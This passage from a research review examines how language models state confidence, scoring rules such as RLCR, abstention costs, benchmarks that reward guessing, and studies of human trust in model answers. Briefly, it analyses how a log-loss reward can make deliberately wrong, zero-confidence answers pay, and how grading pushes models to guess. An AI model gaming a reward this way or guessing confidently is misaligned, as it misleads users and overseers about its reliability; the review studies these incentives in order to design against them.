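where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The first term rewards correctness and the second subtracts the Brier score. With a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.1 loses only 0.01.

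It might seem that a model could gain by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. To see why it can't, suppose an answer has probability p of being right. Its expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

which is highest when q = p, and then equals p². An honest model therefore earns most by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, less than any answer with a chance of being right.

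Some proper scoring rules can reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose when they are combined with a reward for correctness. If log loss replaces the Brier score, an honest answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). At p = 0.5 this is −0.19, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which has a reward of 0. The honest answer has the higher expected reward only when p exceeds about 0.65. *Rewarding Doubt* (2026) uses a logarithmic reward. A two-stage version avoids the problem by training for correct answers first and then training only the confidence.

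The RLCR paper trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. It removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so many questions could not be answered with certainty. The classifier in the table is a second fine-tuned copy of the base model that reads each finished solution and estimates whether it is right. "Other datasets" is the average over six sets of trivia, mathematics, science and common-sense questions.

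| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| The same, with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
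| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point on HotpotQA and raised it by two points elsewhere. Its ECE of 0.03 makes its confidence look more informative than it was, since its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, only slightly better than the base-rate estimator's 0.235. The linear probe was a weak baseline because it used only the last layer, where probes often do worse than in the middle of the model.

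Training on mathematics with RLCR gave nearly the same accuracy as ordinary training (72.7% against 72.9%) and cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The classifier had the same ECE as RLCR but a better AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). Brief fine-tuning on written analyses of uncertainty before RLCR raised AUROC to 0.78, but it cut accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%, about seven points below RLCR alone.

In RLCR, the model writes such an analysis before it states its confidence, but the reward affects calibration more than the analysis does. Without the analysis, the trained model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. A model trained only for correctness had an ECE of 0.34 even with the analysis.

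### Why low confidence is hard to reinforce

A model trained by reinforcement learning learns only from outputs it produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three reasoning models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. They show that a reward strengthens any confidence value in proportion to how often the model already states it. If a model states a confidence of 0.2 once in a thousand responses, training barely strengthens that choice, even where 0.2 would earn the highest reward.

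In their RLCR run on Qwen3-8B, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise. The trained model was 39 points less accurate on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, yet its average confidence was only about 10 points lower. Xi and colleagues saw an extreme case with a similar reward on Qwen3-14B, where average confidence was still between 0.91 and 0.93 after more than 400 training steps. They had tuned the training only lightly, so the reward might still work on that model.

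Wang and colleagues fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning so that it uses the whole confidence scale. They sample 50 answers to each question and label each answer with the average of two numbers: the share of the 50 that were right, and 1 if that answer was right or 0 if it was wrong. If the model solves a question 20% of the time, its right answers get 0.6 and its wrong ones 0.1, so the average label across all 50 is still 0.2. They then select equal numbers of examples for each label. The model learns to state confidence from every example but learns reasoning only from the correct ones, so it isn't trained to imitate wrong solutions.

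| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Fine-tuning only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Fine-tuning, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Fine-tuning combined with RLCR did best on every measure here, and the fine-tuning stage also improved results with four other reward designs. RLCR alone still raised AUROC well above the original model's on these benchmarks, so the shortage of low-confidence samples slows learning but does not prevent it.

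This is the same difficulty that made Cacioli's first experiment fail, where a filter had removed the low labels. With either method, the model has to practise stating low confidence. We don't yet know whether probe labels or rewards work better, because no study has compared well-tuned versions of both on the same model. Rewards need no access to activations and can also raise accuracy, while probe labels require much less computation.

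### Learning to hedge without self-knowledge

A model could learn to sound suitably unsure without using any information about its own knowledge. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found that a single direction in a model's activations governs how uncertain its wording sounds, but that this direction correlates only moderately with how much the model's answers vary in meaning. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, try to connect the wording to this variation by adding hedges to a model's sampled answers according to how much they disagree.

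A student trained on probe labels could still learn at least two shortcuts. It might associate low numbers with certain kinds of questions, such as those about minor historical figures. This could work quite well on TriviaQA, where the wording of a question predicts success about as well as the activations do. The student might also base its number on the tone of its own reasoning. Xi and colleagues' filter may encourage this, since it keeps only examples in which the tone and the number agree.

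Some results suggest that their student learned more than this. It was trained only on trivia, but on MATH-500 its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.718 for the student that kept the original numbers. Cues about trivia topics can't explain that difference, although hesitant reasoning might. On the other factual datasets, a regression on four surface features, including response length and the number of hesitations, had an AUROC of 0.697, compared with 0.783 for the student.

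The classifier in the RLCR study judges solutions without access to the activations of the model that wrote them. Its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.66, almost equal to RLCR's 0.69, and it did better than RLCR on mathematics. So a model may need little more than the text to state a good confidence on the subject it was trained for. RLCR was clearly better on unfamiliar subjects, possibly because it used its own internal state. The comparison is not exact, though, because the classifier was judging another model's solutions.

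*Making LLMs Say What They Know* uses activation patching to test whether a model's stated confidence comes from its internal confidence. Changing the activation where the model writes its confidence shifted the number in the expected direction about 90% of the time and left 83% of answers unchanged, while patching the middle of the question had no such effect. This locates the information that determines the number but not its source, since a cue from the question's wording would pass through the same position.

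A stronger test would change what a model knows while keeping the wording of the questions similar. Researchers could write matched pairs of questions about obscure people, teach the trained model the answer to one question in each pair, and then ask for its confidence in both. A model that draws on its own knowledge should become more confident only about the facts it has learned, while one that relies on wording would rate both alike. To test the second shortcut, researchers could remove the hesitant phrases from a finished chain of reasoning without changing its facts, and check whether the model's stated confidence rises.

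## What fewer errors cost in useful answers

A developer with a good confidence estimate can reduce errors by withholding every answer below a chosen confidence, but this also removes right answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a calibrated confidence of 0.6. About 60 are right and 40 are wrong, and the score doesn't distinguish them. Withholding all 100 avoids about 40 errors but discards about 60 right answers, a loss Yona and colleagues call the utility tax. Because the 0.6 is already accurate, only better discrimination between right and wrong answers can reduce this loss.

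### The loss per 1,000 questions

Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, 75% of them right. They gave each answer a random score between 0 and 1, from a distribution that favored high scores for right answers and low scores for wrong ones. The two distributions overlapped enough to give an AUROC of 0.71. After they recalibrated the scores with isotonic regression, the smECE was only 0.014, so miscalibration can't explain the losses that followed.

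Raising the threshold for answering until the error rate fell from 25% to 5% removed 52% of the model's right answers. The loss is about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and falls below 5% only at 0.95 or more. The table gives these figures per 1,000 questions and adds a chance-level score and a perfect score for comparison.

| AUROC | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Withheld | Right answers lost |
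|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 150 | 50 | 800 | 80% |
| 0.71 | 360 | 50 | 590 | 52% |
| 0.85 | 540 | 50 | 410 | 28% |
| 0.95 | 713 or more | 50 | 237 or fewer | Under 5% |
| 1.00 | 750 | 50 | 200 | 0% |

The error rate here is the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, including the questions on which the model abstains. At an AUROC of 0.71, 12% of the 410 answers given are wrong. To reduce that share to 5%, the model would have to withhold far more right answers. According to the formulas for the simulated distributions, it would give only about 20 of the 750 right answers, because some wrong answers score nearly as high as the best right ones.

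Removing each further error also means losing more right answers. By the same formulas, removing the first 50 errors loses about 27 right answers, while going from 100 errors to 50 loses roughly 180. The 5% target corresponds to a decision threshold of about 0.82, which suits someone who loses between four and five times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one. If the loss and the gain are equal, the best policy is to stop after removing roughly the first 50 errors.

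The losses at AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.85 don't depend much on the distributions that Yona and colleagues chose. With two bell curves of equal width they are 52% and 27%, though the loss at 0.95 is then about 7%. Less regular scores can give very different losses at the same AUROC. For example, one estimator might give high confidence to 465 of the 750 right answers and 50 of the 250 wrong ones, and low confidence to the rest. Its AUROC is 0.71, but it reaches the 5% target with a loss of only 38%. A second estimator, also with an AUROC of 0.71, might give 105 of the wrong answers a low score and everything else the same higher score. It can remove those 105 errors without losing any right answers, but after that it can only discard answers at random. For this reason Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the whole curve of right answers against errors, and judging a new method by how many right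 answers it keeps at a fixed error rate.

### Accuracy and abstention in current models

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA with 1,000 questions, which models answer without search. In the 2025 results that Yona and colleagues plotted, most models rarely declined a question and made many errors. The few that were more reliable on the questions they attempted declined many others, so they gave fewer right answers overall. No model came close to combining high reliability with many right answers. The best accuracy has probably risen since then. Gemini 2.5 Pro led in 2025, and *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic report from April 2026, gives 70.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. But accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model guesses.

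*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures both. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the benchmark, reported at its release in November 2025 that the leading models scored only slightly above zero. The next table shows some later results, with the shares of wrong and unanswered questions calculated from the published accuracy and net score.

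| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partly answered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 56% | 40% | 4% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its lead comes more from giving correct answers than from avoiding wrong ones. It failed to answer 21% of the questions correctly, and on more than half of those it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Its predecessor, Fable 5, was similar. According to *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 topped the ranking in June 2026 but came only 15th at avoiding wrong answers when it didn't have the right one. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so the last row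 of the table isn't comparable with the others.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is at the other extreme. It gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it didn't get right, so to at most 4% of all questions. Its accuracy was at most about 66%, since anything higher would have put its net score in the top three. But a low rate doesn't prove good discrimination. On version 1, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in a model with about a billion parameters, which presumably declined to answer nearly every question.

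From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, errors fell from 40% to 22% of questions, and right answers fell by one percentage point. With the simulated scores, removing that share of errors would have lowered right answers by about nine points. The smaller drop looks like evidence against a heavy utility tax. Gemini 3.1 Pro may be better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones than the simulation assumes, or it may know more facts than Gemini 3 Pro, which would hide part of the loss. The published scores fit both explanations.

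Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which shares its weights with Fable 5.1, gives a clearer example of trading abstentions for wrong answers. On the public AA-Omniscience questions, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The difference between their net scores was within the margin of error.

### Tests that reward guessing

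Some errors are unavoidable for a model that always answers. Nothing about a person predicts their birthday, so a model can know it only by having read it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. But they point out that a system could avoid every error by answering from a fixed database and otherwise replying "I don't know". In their view, models still guess after post-training because the tests that developers care about penalise that reply.

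When a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing false statements.

The simulated model illustrates the effect. The table compares the version that answers all 1,000 questions with the version that withholds 590 of them.

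| Points lost per wrong answer | Answers everything | Withholds 590 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | 360 |
| 1 | 500 | 310 |
| 3 | 0 | 210 |
| 9 | −1,500 | −90 |

Under ordinary grading, the cautious version makes a fifth as many errors as the other version but gets less than half its score. With a penalty of 3 per error, the cautious version scores higher. With a penalty of 9, it should have withheld even more answers.

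Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to established benchmarks and stating them explicitly. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if confidence is above a given threshold, and the penalty for a mistake would match that threshold, as it does in tool-calling utility. (For a threshold of 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2 points, but the right figure is 3.) Stating the threshold would let a model adapt to it, because no single model can suit every user if the threshold is secret. So far models adapt poorly and, as described earlier, keep answering when a prompt states a high penalty, so they would also need training on stated penalties.

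Yona and colleagues emphasize limited discrimination more than incentives. The two explanations are compatible, because discrimination determines which combinations of right answers and errors a model can reach, and grading influences which of them developers choose.

Changing the reward changes how often a model abstains. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for a right answer or an expression of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. The original model rarely abstained, but the trained model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. Accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Per 1,000 questions, the trained model gave about 180 right answers and 268 wrong ones, compared with slightly over 200 right and more than 700 wrong for the original. A model that expressed uncertainty on every question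 would have earned the full reward, so this reward alone can't keep a model useful. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the credit for "I don't know" and found that moderate values reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, mainly in larger models.

### Answering with a hedge

Yona and colleagues propose that a model can give an answer and express doubt about it, as well as answer outright or abstain. They redefine a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge no longer counts as one. The hedge should reflect the model's own uncertainty about that particular answer, a property they call faithful uncertainty.

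Faithfulness is 1 minus the average absolute difference between a model's intrinsic confidence and its decisiveness. Intrinsic confidence in a claim is the share of the model's repeated samples that don't contradict it. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would assign to the claim from its wording alone, as estimated by another language model. Suppose a model answers "1961" six times out of ten and gives other years the rest of the time, so its intrinsic confidence is 0.6. If it writes "It was 1961" and a reader would take that as certain, the faithfulness is 0.6. Wording that conveys a 60% chance would score 1. When the average gives equal weight to every level of confidence, a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence scores 0.5. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

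This standard aligns a model's words with its consistency, regardless of whether its answers are correct. If the model gives the same wrong year ten times out of ten, its intrinsic confidence is 1, so stating that year as a plain fact is perfectly faithful and hedging would lower the score. Yona and colleagues accept this and call such errors honest mistakes, which only more knowledge can fix. Methods that train on correctness, such as RLCR, would penalise the same answer.

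Their standard has the advantage of being easier to meet, because a model's tendency to contradict itself is a property of its own weights, while the facts it lacks are not available to it. Teaching the model to report that tendency is still difficult because training examples are fixed while the model's knowledge changes during training, a problem they call the bootstrapping paradox. If the model can answer a question, an example that replies "I don't know" teaches it false doubt. Labels computed from the model's own answers or activations reduce this problem, though they too can become outdated as training continues.

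The simulation suggests that hedging leaves the trade-off between trust and usefulness to the reader, although Yona and colleagues say that it "dissolves" under their proposal. If the model hedges the 590 answers it would otherwise have withheld, the reader gets all 750 right answers, but 390 of them carry a hedge, as do 200 wrong ones. About 66% of the hedged answers are right, compared with 88% of the others. A reader who can easily check a hedged answer gains a lot, because most of them are correct. One who can't check must decide whether to act on an answer with a two-in-three chance of being right. Even so, graded hedges have an advantage over abstention, because they let a trivia player and a pharmacist each apply their own threshold instead of imposing one on everybody.

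### Objections to the proposal

People may prefer decisive answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that the people whose ratings guide post-training often favour confident answers over hedged ones, so models learn to sound sure. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal covers factual questions, not creative work, and that a hedge can be small, such as a flag on one date or one line of code. These limits make hedging less of a nuisance, but they don't change what raters reward. A rater who can't tell that a confident answer is false will still choose it over a hedged one, so training will keep favouring confident answers unless it also penalises confident errors.

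Others expect better probes to solve this problem. If models represent truth internally, researchers could learn to read it, and models could then withhold wrong answers without losing many correct ones. Yona and colleagues doubt that a single representation of truth covers every obscure fact. They point out that truthfulness probes often fail on new kinds of data, and that an AUROC of 0.95 is far above any result reported for tasks that depend on knowledge.

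This last claim looks too strong, judging by the probe that Xi and colleagues trained on Qwen3-14B. Its AUROC ranged from 0.704 on SimpleQA to 0.948 on TriviaQA. If its scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, removing four-fifths of the wrong answers would also remove about 7% of the right ones on TriviaQA, 14% on EntityQuestions, 31% on NQ-open and 53% on SimpleQA. The utility tax therefore varies greatly with the questions. Yona and colleagues' headline figure fits SimpleQA, which asks about the kind of obscure facts they focus on, but it overstates the loss on more ordinary trivia.

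A third group would prioritize factual knowledge because it has been improving quickly. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that errors on questions answered from memory fell by 35% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. More knowledge also reduces the share of right answers lost to abstention. If the simulated model were right 90% of the time with the same score distributions, it would lose about 20% of its right answers in reaching a 5% error rate. Yona and colleagues reply that the two goals are complementary and that developers already have strong reasons to improve models' knowledge.

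Models may have stored more facts than their answers show. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tests separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can recall it. Dickson's *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts they can't directly recall* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the tested facts but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. The storage percentages could be somewhat high, because the storage test supplies the text surrounding the fact, which may help a model guess. Longer reasoning recovered up to 65% of the facts that models couldn't recall directly. However, Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which longer reasoning led to more hallucinations and less abstention.

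### When the model can search or act

An agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, can look up an answer instead of withholding it. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses k, a search costs c, and an answer found by searching is right with probability s. Answering from memory with confidence p earns p − (1 − p)k on average, and searching earns s − (1 − s)k − c. Searching is better when

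p < s − c/(1 + k).

If a search succeeds 95% of the time and lowers the score by 0.2, and a wrong answer lowers it by 3, the agent should search whenever its confidence is below 0.90.

Poor discrimination is less costly here. If the simulated model searches for the 590 answers it would have withheld, and 95% of those searches succeed, it ends up with about 920 right answers and 80 wrong ones. The 390 right answers that it doubted now cost an unnecessary search each, but most of them reach the user. Searching for all 1,000 would give 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones. (Obscure facts may be harder to find, so the real gains could be smaller.)

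Yona and colleagues argue that tools make awareness of uncertainty more important, because an agent without it searches too often or too rarely. The example supports this when searches are slow or expensive, but an agent can do well by always searching when they are fast, cheap and reliable. Grading only the final answer doesn't separate such an agent from one that knows when it needs help, so Yona and colleagues recommend also penalising searches for facts the model already knows.

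Confidence matters more when a source contradicts the model's memory. Suppose exactly one of the two is right, their errors are independent, and the source is right 80% of the time. If the model's confidence is 0.95, its answer has an 83% chance of being right. If its confidence is 0.6, the chance is 27%, and it should accept the source. This calculation works only if confidence matches the probability of being correct, which faithful uncertainty doesn't guarantee. An agent that measured confidence by its own consistency would reject a correct source whenever it consistently gave the same wrong answer.

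An agent can ask the user before taking an action it can't undo, such as deleting files. The same inequality applies, where c is the burden of interrupting the user and s is the probability that the user decides correctly.

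## Whether people's trust follows a model's reliability

The decision rules in earlier sections require a probability that the answer is right, but chatbot users rarely have one. They see an answer, usually with a few sentences of explanation, and have to judge from the text whether to believe it.

### What people infer from an ordinary answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's judgements of answers with the models' own confidence. When *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study, UC Irvine (2025) quoted Steyvers on "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

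In the main experiments, 301 participants in the United States each judged 40 answers. Some saw MMLU multiple-choice questions answered by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. All participants read each answer with an explanation from the model and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers took from token probabilities for the multiple-choice questions and from P(True) for the trivia.

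The next table gives the results for the 122 participants who saw ordinary explanations.

| Model | ECE, model | ECE, people | AUROC, model | AUROC, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

People overestimated the accuracy of all three models. They were also only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better at this than the others.

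The choice of questions may explain some of the overestimation. The researchers picked questions that spread the model's confidence evenly, which made the set harder than usual. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a larger trivia sample correctly, but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so a person who expected its usual accuracy would have overestimated it on these questions. PaLM 2's accuracy was about the same on both sets (51% and 50%), so the choice of questions can't explain why people overestimated that model. It also can't explain the low AUROC, which doesn't depend on how high the estimates are overall.

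### Length and wording

The other 179 participants saw explanations that varied in length and in stated confidence. An explanation could begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". It could be long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words), or just a nine-word statement of the answer and the confidence level.

People rated answers as more likely to be correct when the model sounded more confident and when its explanation was longer. The longer explanations did not help them find the errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

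Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence. No participant used such a model, because the researchers had rotated the three wordings across questions regardless of the model's confidence. For the estimate, they kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" for a confidence of up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" up to 0.75, and "sure" above that.

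| Model | People's ECE, ordinary explanation | People's ECE, matched wording | People's AUROC, ordinary explanation | People's AUROC, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

These figures are somewhat too favorable because the researchers chose the cutoffs that worked best on the same ratings used to calculate them. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried, the GPT-3.5 group had an ECE of 0.203 and an AUROC of 0.649, still better than with ordinary explanations.

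Matched wording improved participants' estimates but not the accuracy of their own answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The wording helped them recognise doubtful answers, but they didn't know enough about the subjects to find better ones.

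### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer 48 questions. Participants agreed with 33 of its 34 correct first answers and nine of its 13 incorrect ones. They were about as confident when they agreed with a wrong answer as when they agreed with a right one.

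The main experiment had 308 participants in the United States. Each answered eight two-choice factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Theta was right on four of the eight, which participants did not know. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
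|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

With neither, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers used only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. On these questions, the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible. The useful comparison is between each row and the first.

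Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. But the sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Broken or irrelevant links might make an answer look more credible without helping people check it.

If the rates in the table held for other models, adding an explanation to the sources would help people answer more questions correctly when the model was right more than about 57% of the time. Below that, they would do better with sources alone.

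Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time and went along with Theta the other 63%. Those who had sources but didn't open them gave the right answer 24% of the time. People who open sources may be more careful in general, so the sources may not account for the whole difference.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the explanations for right answers did. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Because only three explanations were contradictory, the difference may partly reflect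 the questions themselves.

### Reasoning traces and two-sided explanations

Many models now also show users their reasoning or a summary of it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how this affects people who can follow a solution but probably couldn't produce one. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

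There were five conditions with 25 people in each. "False trust" in the table is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Explanation of why it is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
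| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The table gives little support to the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that they increase false trust. People who saw the full trace accepted more right answers than those who saw no explanation, but no more wrong ones. By the paper's own measure, false trust was highest with no explanation. Only the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers, by four percentage points.

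The paper recommends showing people arguments for and against an answer, the condition in which they accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so a seven-point difference between two conditions is roughly one standard error. Overall, people judged 60.4% of answers correctly with these two-sided explanations, the same as with the full trace.

Better evidence of misplaced trust comes from asking participants whether the explanation helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When participants saw a full trace and found it helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 44% of the accepted answers were wrong. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 36%, and their judgements were more accurate (67% correct, compared with 56%). Participants answered this question after judging the answer, so accepting an answer may also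 have made the trace seem more helpful.

People rated the one-sided explanations highest, calling them helpful in 83% of responses, compared with 57% for the full traces. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote these explanations afterwards from only the question and the answer, so they could not have shown how R1 reached its answer.

### When people can check the work

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), trust followed correctness. Thirty participants judged plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms with two grippers. Some plans came from a conventional search program, which was always correct. Others came from GPT-4o, and half of those were correct.

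Participants rated their trust in each planner from 1 to 7, before and after learning whether the plan worked. The average rating went from 5.68 to 6.27 for the search program and from 3.97 to 3.85 for GPT-4o.

People in the experiment could discover the errors in two ways. They could check the plans themselves, because they saw where each ball started and where it had to end up, and the plan listed every move in plain words. Before hearing whether a plan was right, they correctly accepted or rejected 88% of the search program's plans and 76% of GPT-4o's. They also got feedback, so they knew whether a planner's first plan had worked by the time they rated its second. This probably widened the gap in trust.

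Explanations raised the share of correct decisions about GPT-4o's plans from 76% to 88% but had no significant effect on trust. The researchers wrote these explanations by hand, and each one included whether the plan was right. Participants had this information before deciding, so it is surprising that 12% of decisions were still wrong.

In another condition, participants could ask GPT-4o to revise a plan from a step they chose. They judged the revised plans slightly less accurately (69%) but reported slightly more trust. Neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may assume a revised plan has been corrected and so examine it less closely.

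This study shows that people can learn to trust a perfect planner more than one that fails half the time when the puzzles are short and feedback comes quickly. It doesn't show whether they would notice a smaller difference, such as between models that are right 85% and 95% of the time, or how they would judge medical advice they can't check.

### When people stop checking

People may not take the time to check an answer even when they can. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Each decision came with three requirements, which stayed on the screen. Each participant saw three responses. One met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one, for example by proposing a lock that would arrive in two weeks when the participant needed it installed within one. Participants needed no outside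 knowledge to spot these mistakes.

For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. The table compares the two groups.

| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct response unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty response unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

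Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the assistant followed participants' preferences after asking questions, while the software picked options at random for the other group. But people also seemed to check less carefully. When the mistake was in a part of the plan that the assistant had asked about, 23% of participants' replies pointed it out, compared with 37% when it was in another part. The questions had nothing to do with whether the response met the requirements, but people seem to have taken them as a sign that the assistant had handled that part correctly.

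### What users do in real conversations

Participants in experiments know that someone is studying their judgement. Biswas and Lin instead looked at how people respond to answers in ordinary use, using 98,007 conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to release. These came mainly from ChatGPT, but also from Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. In 368,644 exchanges, a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model sorted the replies by whether the user asked for support for the answer, disputed it, or carried on.

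Users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned at least 71% of the answers. Conversations about technical help or looking up information were more than twice as likely to be in this group as conversations about writing. One possible reason is that technical errors are often easy to notice, for instance when code fails to run.

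The wording of an answer was a weak predictor of what the user did next. Users requested support slightly more often after answers that expressed uncertainty. The task, the user's aim and the point in the conversation predicted the user's reply better (average AUROC 0.592) than the features of the answer did (average AUROC 0.551), but neither set predicted it well.

Users in these records also seem to rarely get the kind of sources that helped in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The method for detecting these appeals produced many false alarms, but after a rough correction, the appeals still outnumbered web addresses by about 16 to 1. The released records may lack some links that users saw at the time.

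### What each kind of evidence can show

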